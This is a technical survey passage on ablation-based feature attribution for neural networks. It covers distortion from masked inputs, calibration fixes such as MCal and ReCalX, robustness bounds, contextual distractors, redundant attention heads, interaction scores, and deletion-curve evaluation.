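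Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, check the network's confidence instead. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. They measured the calibration error of image classifiers at different ablation levels, which requires true labels. Replacing patches with zeros gave a worst-case error of 0.418 for a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and 0.262 for a vision transformer. Blurring them instead cut the transformer's error to 0.037 but left the ResNet's at 0.416. For most of the networks the error tended to grow as they ablated more of the image, but the ResNet-50 was worst at the lower levels, so light ablation isn't always safer.

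In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) break the outputs on ablated inputs into separate effects for each combination of features, such as a bird's forehead, eyes and beak appearing together. They then measure how much of these effects a replacement rule leaves behind or newly creates, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, replacement with the mean scored 0.30 and replacement with zero scored 1.17. The order reversed on small photographs, with 0.80 for the mean and 0.66 for zero, so a rule that works on one data set needs checking again on the next. Conditional replacement scored about 0.4 on both data sets.

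### How exposed an average is

The Shapley value gives every context size the same weight, so half of its weight falls on contexts with less than half the features present. For an image of 196 patches, three quarters of the weight falls on contexts with more than a quarter of the patches missing. Random ablation with a keep rate of 0.5 almost always produces inputs with about half their features missing. For COAR, Shah and colleagues removed only 5% or 10% of a network's components, so the ablated networks stayed much closer to the intact one.

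Some of the distortion cancels because each marginal effect is a difference between two outputs, and both come from ablated inputs unless the context contains every other feature. If ablation shifts the output by an amount that depends only on how many features are missing, every feature's Shapley value falls by the shift for the empty input divided by the number of features, so the ranking stays the same. For example, if the shift for a blank image is 2 and the image has 196 patches, each patch's value falls by about 0.01. Distortion can change the ranking only if it depends on which features are missing or on how they interact with the ones that remain.

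### Masked images

Jain and colleagues found distortion of that kind in image classifiers. They compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network needs a complete image, so for the ResNet they painted 16×16-pixel patches black. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, called tokens, and the set can have any size, so for ViT-S they left tokens out.

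When half the patches were black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. With only a quarter of the image black, most of the ResNet's predictions were already unrelated to its original ones. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blackened first, which suggests that the blackening did more harm than the loss of content. Other colors gave similar results. Blurring did less harm, but it didn't remove all the information, since people could still roughly recognise a fully blurred image.

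To see how this affects attribution, Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a popular sampled ablation method, with eight different mask colors. For the ResNet, the top patches under one color overlapped with those under another hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no color, so this agreement is not evidence that the rankings were right.

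In a second, more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing patches by the ResNet's own LIME ranking changed its predictions about as often as removing them at random, but the transformer's own ranking changed its predictions clearly more often than either a random ranking or the ResNet's. Painting patches black also harmed the transformer much less than the ResNet, so part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture and not from dropping tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) drops tokens for the same reason, and shows masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies and the transformers classify correctly.

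### Masked text and the role of chance

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that if replacing a word lowers a trained network's confidence, the replacement caused the drop. They object to scoring features on unfamiliar inputs because people expect a score to reflect what the network learned from its data, and on such inputs the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random starting weights.

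One example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, an analyst replaces it with a special mask token and records the change in output. The training data never contained that token on its own, so the network never learned what to output for it, yet that output affects every score.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, with a different random seed for each copy. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the network's attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with the mask token. Replacing them with vectors of zeros gave accuracy up to 10 percentage points lower than using the mask token. Replacing them with plausible words from another language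 model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the ablated inputs are. The result for plausible words makes this doubtful, since they should give the most natural text of the five. A likely explanation is that a plausible new word can change a sentence's meaning, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Accuracy would then fall because the network responds to the new meaning, not because the sentence is unfamiliar.

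### Training with masks

If ablation causes distortion because the network has never seen ablated inputs, one can include them in its training. Hase and colleagues added an ablated copy of every example to each training batch, keeping the original label and between 5% and 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ablated text rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets.

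Jain and colleagues retrained their image classifiers with half the patches missing. The ResNet then kept its predictions with many more patches removed, and its LIME ranking now beat a random one. Retraining hardly changed the transformer, so they concluded that it didn't need it.

Training with masks can also make explanations look worse. A common test removes the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. For explanations found by random search, the fall was up to 24 points smaller in mask-trained networks than in standard ones. Hase and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find some set of words whose removal moves the confidence to 0 or 1. A large drop may therefore occur partly because the network responds erratically to text with missing words.

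### MCal: correcting the outputs

Retraining requires access to the network's weights and takes a lot of compute. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network alone and correct only its outputs. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Their method, MCal, takes the list of logits z for an ablated input and applies an affine map:

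R(z) = Wz + b

With m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. To fit them, one records the class the network predicts for each clean input. Then one runs the network on ablated versions of the same inputs and chooses W and b so that the corrected logits give the recorded class a high probability. A brain-scan classifier with four classes requires fitting only 20 numbers.

A made-up example shows how such a small correction can work. Suppose the log-odds of "tumor" are +3 for clean scans with a tumor and −3 for clean scans without one. With half the patches black, they fall to −1 and −5, so the network calls every scan healthy. Adding 3 gives +2 and −2, which makes every prediction correct again. The ablated outputs still separated the two kinds of scan, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. If both kinds had scored −4, no correction of the logits could have separated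 them. Sridhar and colleagues argue from MCal's success that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs.

The fitting problem is convex, because the corrected logits are linear in W and b, and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits. It therefore has no local minima worse than the global one, and different starting points should lead to equally good corrections. The best affine correction may still be a poor one, however. With many classes, it may also overfit. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require fitting about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest regularisation or a diagonal W in such cases.

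The bias depends on how much is missing, so they fit a separate calibrator for each ablation rate, in steps of one sixteenth for images and one tenth for text and tables. Each ablated input then goes to the calibrator with the closest rate. They tested this on medical data, with a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions, and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, for tables. The table shows the missingness bias, averaged over ablation rates for MCal:

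| Data | No repair | Different replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
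| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

"Different replacement" means using the average pixel color for images and deleting words for text. "Architecture" means blocking attention to the missing parts in the transformers and using XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values.

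MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight data sets, and retraining has the lowest on the brain scans. The comparison gives MCal an advantage because it used a separate calibrator for every ablation rate, while the retrained models were trained only at a rate of one half. MCal usually did worse than retraining when it used a single calibrator for all rates. But the calibrators take seconds to fit, and accuracy on ablated inputs held steady or improved.

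Choosing a model that accepts missing features does not always avoid the problem, as the architecture column shows. XGBoost's built-in handling more than doubled the bias on two of the three tables. Blocking attention to missing patches made the brain-scan transformer slightly worse than painting them black did, although a similar approach had worked well for Jain and colleagues on ImageNet.

Decker and colleagues propose a more cautious correction, ReCalX, which divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature, and fits a different temperature to the true labels at each level of ablation. This reduced the ResNet-50's worst calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. The standard practice of fitting one temperature to clean inputs had slightly increased the vision transformer's worst error. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest, so ReCalX can make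 a wrong prediction less confident but can't correct it. Decker and colleagues chose this restriction because arbitrary changes to the outputs could distort the behavior they set out to explain.

### What the repairs change

Mask training can change the reliance that someone wants to measure. For example, the loan network reads only the salary reported by the applicant. If its developers retrain it with random fields missing, it has to learn to use the employer's figure when the applicant's is absent. The retrained network's scores will correctly show reliance on both figures, but the original network used only the applicant's. Hase and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training with masks from the start and using the resulting network for the task itself, so the scores describe the network in use.

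MCal and ReCalX don't change the network's weights, but a separate correction for each ablation rate can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the log-odds are 4 when feature x1 is present and 0 when it is absent, and x2 has no effect. The Shapley values are 4 and 0. If the calibrator halves the log-odds whenever either feature is missing, the output for x1 alone becomes 2 and the output for both stays at 4, so adding x2 to x1 appears to contribute 2. The Shapley values become 3 and 1, even though removing x2 changes only which correction is applied. With many features, each unused one would get only a little credit, but their combined share could be sizeable. A single calibrator for all rates avoids this problem but corrects the bias less well.

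Fitting to the clean prediction can also hide a real loss of information. If ablation removes the tumor from a scan, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction from what remains. But if nine in ten scans in the fitting data contain a tumor, the calibrator may learn that "healthy" on a heavily ablated scan usually goes with "tumor" on the clean one, and change the prediction back. The attribution method then misses a drop it should have recorded. Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift towards "healthy" in their brain scans persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumors are most likely to be. This is some evidence that lost information isn't the only cause of the drift, but it doesn't show how much of the correction to a particular scan is justified.

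MCal is fitted to the class that the network predicts for the clean input, not to the probability it assigns to that class. When nothing is ablated, multiplying the logits by a larger number always improves the fit, which pushes every prediction towards certainty. A network that gave a tumor a probability of 60% could end up giving it 99%. Fitting to the clean probabilities instead would remove this push towards certainty.

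Sridhar and colleagues report that calibration improves explanations of the brain-scan classifier. When they kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, the calibrated model retained more of its original confidence. This is weak evidence that the rankings improved, because the calibrator is fitted to preserve predictions on ablated inputs and would probably have helped the model retain confidence even if the patches had been ranked at random.

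### Robustness bounds

Mathematical bounds can show how much unreal inputs could matter in the worst case. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, consider two networks that behave almost identically on real data. Let Q be the probability that an ablated input, under the chosen replacement rule, is realistic. Then for any set S of kept features,

difference in v(S) ≤ Q × (largest difference on realistic inputs) + (1 − Q) × (largest difference possible)

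Suppose two networks output probabilities that never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic inputs. If 90% of the ablated inputs are realistic, the networks' value functions can differ by up to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11. If only 10% are realistic, the limit rises to about 0.90, close to the maximum possible difference of 1. A model's behavior on unrealistic inputs can therefore make its scores misleading about how it behaves on realistic ones.

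A feature's score can differ by at most twice the largest difference in v. This factor of two is the same for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect, so switching between them doesn't by itself improve the worst case. Switching to the leave-one-out effect can still help indirectly, because it uses only inputs with at most one feature missing, and more of those may be realistic.

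With conditional replacement every ablated input is realistic, so Q is 1 and no score in the example can differ by more than 0.02. But conditional replacement may also make the scores more sensitive to small changes in the input, which Lin and colleagues also study. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, v changes no faster than the network's output can, but conditional replacement may make it change faster, because a small change in the kept features can alter which values are plausible for the missing ones. The effect can be large when features nearly determine each other.

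Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the error that poor calibration can cause in the scores for a single input, but it is uninformative at 95% confidence. At that level, the bound on the mean squared error is at least 4.9, but the error can't exceed 4 anyway because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

### When the scores still describe the original network

The factor of two also applies to a network and its repaired version. If their outputs differ by at most 0.05 on every ablated input in the average, each score differs by at most 0.1. The repaired network's scores are then a fair description of the original, but the repair has achieved little. If the repair changes the outputs a lot, what the new scores describe depends on the repair.

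Dropping tokens doesn't change the weights, so the scores describe the original network's response to a smaller set of patches. A mask-trained network's scores describe the original only if both rely on the same features. Matching predictions on clean data don't prove this, because the two salary networks agree on every real application yet rely on different features. MCal's scores describe how well the original network's response to a partial input indicates its prediction from the whole input. This is useful to know and close to the aim of conditional replacement, but it isn't what the network outputs.

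The uncorrected scores describe how the original network behaves under the chosen ablation, including any distortion the ablation causes. Sometimes this is what someone needs to know. For example, if a faulty camera produces black patches, the uncorrected outputs show what the classifier will do with the camera's pictures. A calibrator that isn't part of the deployed system would hide the classifier's mistakes.

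In other cases an analyst can compute corrected and uncorrected scores from the same runs of the network, because MCal and ReCalX only transform logits once the calibrators exist. Comparing the two sets of scores shows whether the correction changes which features rank highest. If it does, the ranking depends on the calibrator as well as on the network.

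## Reading an average when a feature's effect changes with context

Even if every ablated output is sound, an average can hide how a feature's effect changes with context. In the loan example, C, the guarantor, has an effect of +2 in one context and −1 in each of the other three. Its Shapley value is 0 only because these effects cancel when weighted. A field that the network never reads would also score 0, so telling the two apart requires the individual effects behind the average.

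### Effect by context size

*WeightedSHAP* (2022) defines a feature's mean marginal effect at each context size. Plotted together, these means form the feature's profile, and their simple average is the Shapley value. C's profile is 2, −1, −1, so on average it helps only an empty application. The profile of A, the salary as the applicant reports it, is 6, 1.5, 0, so A matters less as the rest of the form fills up.

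Anyone who samples orderings can plot a profile without extra runs of the network by grouping the recorded effects by position, since the size of a feature's context is the number of features restored before it. With 20 features and 1,000 orderings, each feature has about 50 effects at each size. With hundreds of features, pooling neighbouring sizes into ten or so bands makes the means less noisy. Masks drawn at a single keep rate are less useful because nearly all of them keep about the same number of features, but repeating the ablations at several keep rates gives a similar curve, in which C's score falls from positive to negative at a keep rate of 0.42.

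The mean at each context size can also hide variation. A's mean of 1.5 at size one averages an effect of 0 when B (the employer's salary figure) is present and 3 when C is present. A good plot therefore also shows the spread at each size. The standard deviation of the marginal effects, weighted in the same way as the average, summarises the overall spread in one number. It is 1.4 for C, 2.7 for A and 0 for a field that the network ignores. Context size accounts for all of C's variance and about 90% of A's, and the rest of A's comes from which other feature is present.

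Unlike the standard error, this spread across contexts doesn't shrink with more samples, because it is a property of the network. Random replacement values add their own variation to the spread, so one should first average over several of them in each context.

### Contextual distractors

Nagarajan and colleagues study image features that behave like C. They call a feature or group of features D a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the complete image lowers the score of the class being explained by at least some γ > 0:

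v(all) − v(all without D) ≤ −γ

The left side is D's leave-one-out effect, so C is a distractor with γ = 1. The definition allows any effect in smaller contexts, but for their theory, Nagarajan and colleagues assume that D's mean effect never rises as the context grows, which is true of C. Under this assumption, every semivalue gives D a score at least as high as its effect on the complete image, and many give it a higher one.

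They compare semivalues with the least core, another way to divide a group's earnings. The least core requires all the scores to sum to v(all) and the scores in every set S to sum to at least v(S) − ε, where ε is the smallest number that makes this possible. In a business, no group of partners could then earn much more by leaving.

In the loan example, A must get at least 6 − ε, because A alone produces an output of 6. B and C must together get at least 5 − ε, which leaves at most ε for A. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least 3. At ε = 3, the only solution is 3 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C, so C's score now matches its effect on the full application.

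The main theorem bounds the gap between a semivalue and the least core. Its general form simplifies to

semivalue of D − least-core score of D ≥ (semivalue of D − leave-one-out effect of D) − ε

This is because the other features' scores must add up to at least v(all without D) − ε, so D's score can be at most its leave-one-out effect plus ε. For C, the Shapley value exceeds the least-core score by 1, but the bound guarantees only a difference of at least 0 + 1 − 3 = −2. The bound is informative only if ε is small compared with the difference between the average and the leave-one-out effect. A second result, which relies on the assumption about falling effects, is that moving a semivalue's weight to larger contexts can never raise D's score.

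### The marker and the stove

Nagarajan and colleagues added a red marker as a distractor to every dog image and 30% of the cat images in a set of dogs, cats and birds. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to classify the images. They divided each image into 64 patches and ranked random contexts by the network's score for "cat". For each network, they kept 100 cat images in which the marker, on average, raised the score in the lowest-scoring fifth of contexts and lowered it in the highest-scoring fifth.

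| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker's mean effect, lowest-scoring contexts | 0.351 | 0.917 |
| Marker's mean effect, highest-scoring contexts | −0.373 | −1.331 |
| Shapley value per marker patch | 0.220 | 0.419 |
| Keep-rate score at 0.5, per marker patch | 0.076 | 0.355 |
| Least-core score per marker patch | 0.041 | −0.221 |

Ranking contexts by score may exaggerate the reversal. The effect is the score with the marker minus the score without it, so any fluctuation in the score without the marker that disappears once the marker is added will make the effect look smaller in high-scoring contexts. Ranking by score also doesn't test the assumption, which is about context size.

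A sweep over keep rates is better evidence. When the whole marker was treated as one feature, its score on the ResNet was 0.457 above the least-core score at a keep rate of 0.2 and 0.145 below it at 0.8. On the transformer, the difference fell from 1.742 to −0.093. The least-core score stayed the same, so the marker's mean effect must have dropped by about 0.60 on the ResNet and 1.84 on the transformer.

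The other experiment used Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs in which people judged whether visual features belonged to the main object. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for regions outside the main object that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. They compared these with 200 random regions per network that did not show this reversal.

| Regions | Network | Mean Shapley value | Mean least-core score | Regions where the Shapley value was higher |
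|---|---|---|---|---|
| 354 distractors | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| 108 distractors | ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| Random controls | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| Random controls | ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

In a photograph of a stove, the fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core score of 0.85. But adding the fire to one context that already showed much of the stove lowered the score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80.

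These experiments don't show how common distractors are, because the researchers selected images in which the effect changed sign. They say the results describe these images, not ImageNet in general. Their filter also compared weak contexts with strong ones and didn't require a negative effect on the complete image, so some of the regions may not meet the definition of a distractor.

The least-core scores are approximations too. The 64 patches have too many subsets to check them all, so Nagarajan and colleagues imposed the condition only on sampled subsets that kept about half the patches, plus the empty and full images. The proof relies on the subset that contains everything except the distractor, and the sample would almost never include that subset. The experiments therefore show that the two methods differ on these images, but they are a weak test of the theorem's explanation.

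Nagarajan and colleagues warn against averaging only over large contexts, because a feature can support a class when little else is visible, and such an average would miss that. A profile shows the feature's effect in both small and large contexts, and does not require solving for the least core.

### Duplicates

Redundant features also have effects that shrink as the context grows. Suppose k features are copies of each other, and the output rises by g if at least one of them is present. Each copy has an effect of g when all the other copies are absent and 0 otherwise. Its leave-one-out effect is 0, its Shapley value is g/k, and its score at keep rate p is g(1 − p)^(k−1).

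With two copies, random ablation at a keep rate of 0.5 gives each copy a score of g/2, the same as its Shapley value. But with ten copies and g = 6, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.6 and a random-ablation score of only about 0.01. Random ablation at this keep rate is then almost as bad as leave-one-out at detecting the shared information.

The equal split follows from symmetry, which *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes as one of the axioms usually imposed to make attributions fair. It can still produce a misleading ranking. Ten copies worth 6 together would score 0.6 each and rank below an unrelated feature worth 1. One remedy is to score the copies as a single feature. If the two salary figures in the loan example become one feature, its Shapley value is 4.5. C's value rises from 0 to 0.5, because the empty context now has half the weight instead of a third. Grouping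 features can therefore change the scores of features outside the group.

Nearly identical features cause another problem when people want one ranking for several networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. For example, if two loan networks read different but nearly identical salary figures, a faithful ranking must put a different figure first for each network, so it isn't stable. Declaring a tie would make the ranking stable but incomplete, because the order of the two figures would be undecided.

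### Heads that compensate for one another

Inside a language model, redundancy is harder to identify because no one knows in advance which components are copies. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied attention heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They ablated heads in Gemma 2 and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after. Ablating heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 together gave a divergence of 0.004, while the divergences from ablating each one alone summed to 0.019. The paper concludes that such heads compensate for one another.

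Removing head 11 alone gave a divergence of 0.011, more than removing both heads did. Two heads that push the output in opposite directions would produce this pattern. If each head instead compensated for the loss of the other, removing one should change the output little and removing both should change it a lot, as with the two salary figures.

The measure is also a problem because a KL divergence this small grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally and don't interact, their joint divergence would be twice the sum of their separate ones when the shifts are in the same direction, and zero when they are in opposite directions. The paper reports joint-to-separate ratios from 0.16 to 1.74 for six pairs and calls the low ones redundant and the high ones synergistic, but all six could arise without any interaction.

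Gong and colleagues tested compensation in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. When they removed the three main heads, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model then reduced the margin for the right name by a further 0.57. For comparison, they chose from 5,000 random sets of three heads the ones that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Their method ranked a backup above another head about 94% of the time after removal of the main heads, but only 40% of the time after removal of the matched sets. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. The evidence outside this task is weaker. In twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the average rank correlation between their score and measured repair was only 0.12.

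Ahmad and colleagues instead attribute apparent repair to ablation weakening opposition that was already present. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both in Pythia-410M, a small language model. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the contribution of backup heads grew and opposition from copy-suppression heads fell almost to zero.

An average over random contexts can easily miss a backup head, which takes over when the main heads are missing. If masks drop each head with probability 0.05, only one mask in 8,000 drops all three main heads in GPT-2 small. With a drop probability of 0.5, one mask in eight drops all three, but masks also drop half of the other heads on average.

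Joint ablation can also have a large effect when no head compensates for another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that push models to answer from prior knowledge when it conflicts with a picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single ablation would have done so. But single ablations still reduced the margin for the prior answer, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Small effects that simply add up could flip an answer that none of them flips alone, and an additive score would describe them well. Showing an interaction requires comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, on a scale where independent effects add.

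### Interaction scores

The interaction between features i and j in a context S measures how far their effects are from adding up:

interaction of i and j in S = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

A and B have an interaction of −6 in the empty context and −3 when C is present. The negative values mean that the two salary figures overlap.

One can also split the value function into parts, one for each set of features. A set's part is its output minus the parts of all the smaller sets inside it. In the loan example, the parts are 6 for A, 6 for B, 2 for C, −6 for A and B, −3 for A and C, −3 for B and C, and 3 for all three. They sum to 5, the output for the full application. The Shapley value divides each part equally among its members, so C gets 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. C's interactions with the salary figures cancel the 2 it contributes alone.

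The division also shows how much additive scores leave out. If the eight feature sets are equally likely, the best additive formula accounts for 60% of the variance in the output. Adding the three pairwise terms raises this to 97%.

But stopping at pairs can distort the scores. Without the three-way part, C would score −1 and each salary figure would score 1.5, for a total of 2 instead of 5. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this pairwise approximation to choose attention heads to prune. It applies the formula to the entropies of attention patterns rather than ablation effects, so its scores don't estimate how the output would change.

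The main obstacle to estimating interactions is the number of terms. An image with 64 patches has 2,016 pairs, but the smallest network that Shah and colleagues studied with COAR has 2,306 filters and almost 2.7 million pairs. An ordinary regression would need at least one mask per pair to determine all the pairwise terms, and they used 50,000 masks. Scoring interactions of every order among n patches or filters would take 2^n runs.

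Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by measuring a head's effect before and after removing a chosen set of heads. They prove that the difference is exactly the sum of the head's interactions, of every order, with that set. This takes two runs per candidate head and two shared runs, or 284 runs per input for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. However, the analyst has to choose the set first, and interactions of opposite sign can still cancel in the sum.

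### The impossibility theorem

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that SHAP scores need extra information about their stability and their connection to the prediction. Strong interactions between features can break that connection. Günther and colleagues add that SHAP can be uninformative even about a model without interactions, if the model is complex enough. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues helps explain why.

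The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores sum to the network's output for the input minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, has both properties, and so do Shapley values with a fixed baseline or marginal replacement.

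Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple piecewise-linear behavior elsewhere. Networks of moderate size with piecewise-linear units generally are.

Someone might use the scores to decide which of two behaviors a network shows near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with salary. By the theorem, the guaranteed rate of true positives across all networks in the class can't exceed the worst-case rate of false positives, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

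Suppose two networks score applicants on salary alone. Both give 5 to an applicant who earns $50,000 and 0 to an empty form, so salary's contribution is 5 in both. The first network gives 5 for every salary from $40,000 to $60,000, while the second network's score rises steeply from 0 at $45,000 to 10 at $55,000. A $1,000 raise would therefore help the applicant only in the second. If the second network gave an empty form 5 instead, salary's contribution would be 0, even though the score would still rise steeply with salary.

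Salary has the same effect in every context here, so averaging over contexts doesn't cause the failure. The leave-one-out effect and every keep-rate score would fail in the same way. The effect of removing a value doesn't necessarily predict the effect of changing it slightly, or vice versa, so the theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong about removal.

The result also describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used the scores to predict which direction to change a feature in and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

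Complete and linear attributions still work for linear models, and gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can query the network directly. Suppose a network's output can't change faster than its input, and a 5% change in one feature can shift the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, trying five random values in that range has at least a 92% chance of revealing the shift. The number of values needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features that vary together.

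### When an average is the right summary

The case for averaging is that it gives a short summary with a known meaning. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists additivity as one of the Shapley value's axioms. Additivity means that if several networks' outputs are averaged, each feature's score for the combined output is the average of its scores for the individual networks. Neither the least core nor a list of a feature's largest interactions always has this property.

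Some questions are about an average over contexts. Suppose that in applications like the one in the table, A is always filled in, but B and C each go missing one time in ten, independently. If the bank dropped field A from the form, the score would fall by 0.33 on average, which is A's score at a keep rate of 0.9. The leave-one-out effect of 0 would underestimate this drop, because A is useful when the employer's figure is missing. Keep-rate scores also give the best additive prediction, in squared error, of the output when features go missing at that rate.

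The Shapley value is harder to match to a practical question. It corresponds to a keep rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and few forms, sensors or networks lose their parts that way. Unlike the keep-rate scores, it divides the whole output among the features, which is useful for accounting for one prediction. An applicant who asks whether the guarantor hurt this application needs the last point on C's profile, −1.

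## Testing estimates against interventions and known answers

A score from any of these averages implies something about how the network will respond if someone removes or changes a feature, so an analyst can check the score by making that change. The table lists several kinds of test that researchers use, roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence about one trained network.

| Test | What a pass shows |
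|---|---|
| Other attribution methods give similar scores | The methods respond to the same things, right or wrong |
| New networks do worse after retraining without the top features | The data contain no good substitute for those features |
| The method finds a planted answer in another network | The method can work, with those settings, on that kind of network |
| Deletion and insertion curves | The order of the scores suits one sequence of ablations |
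| The scores predict unseen random ablations | The scores fit the network's response to that kind of ablation |
| Ablating the feature does more than ablating a matched control | The effect is more than a general reaction to ablation |
| The scores predict the effect of edits to real inputs | The network behaves as expected on inputs it could actually meet |

A failed test can be more informative than a passed one, because if a method misses a planted answer in a simple network, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one.

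### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, an analyst ranks the features by score, ablates them one after another, starting with the highest, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from the fully ablated input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking should give a large area.

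In the loan example, the Shapley values rank the two salary figures, A and B, above the guarantor, C. Deleting A, B and C in that order changes the output from 5 to 5, then 2, then 0. Deleting C first gives 6, 6 and 0, so the Shapley ranking does better because it lowers the output faster. But the leave-one-out scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and −1, which produce the same order and so the same curve, even though both salary figures score zero. The curves test only the order of the scores, and only on one nested sequence of contexts.

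The result also depends on the replacement rule, even for a linear model. For f = 3x1 + x2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 5, setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5, so x2 ranks first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead shifts the output by 1.5 on average for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so x1 ranks first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Back to the Baseline*. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients, single-feature ablation and RISE (a random-masking method for images) are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when features are replaced with zeros, while plain gradients score best when noise is added.

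A deletion curve is a partly circular test of scores computed with the same replacement values. For a linear model, replacing features with zeros gives the same scores however the contexts are averaged, and those scores are optimal on a deletion curve that also uses zeros. In a neural network, zeros may also cause erratic behavior, which would then affect both the scores and the curve used to check them.

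Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using 11 replacement rules. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from rule to rule. The insertion ranking was steadier because insertion starts from an image with none of its original content, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's normal inputs. This is worrying because a method can score well by quickly restoring whatever makes the image resemble those inputs. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to real ones.

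It helps to replace removed features by a different rule in the test than in the scoring, but no rule is neutral. The rules that removed the most information also moved images furthest from normal ones. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model used to fill the gaps may replace the snow with more snow, and the deletion curve won't show that the network relies on it. Picard and colleagues instead search for a replacement image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images close to normal, but each network needs its own replacement image.

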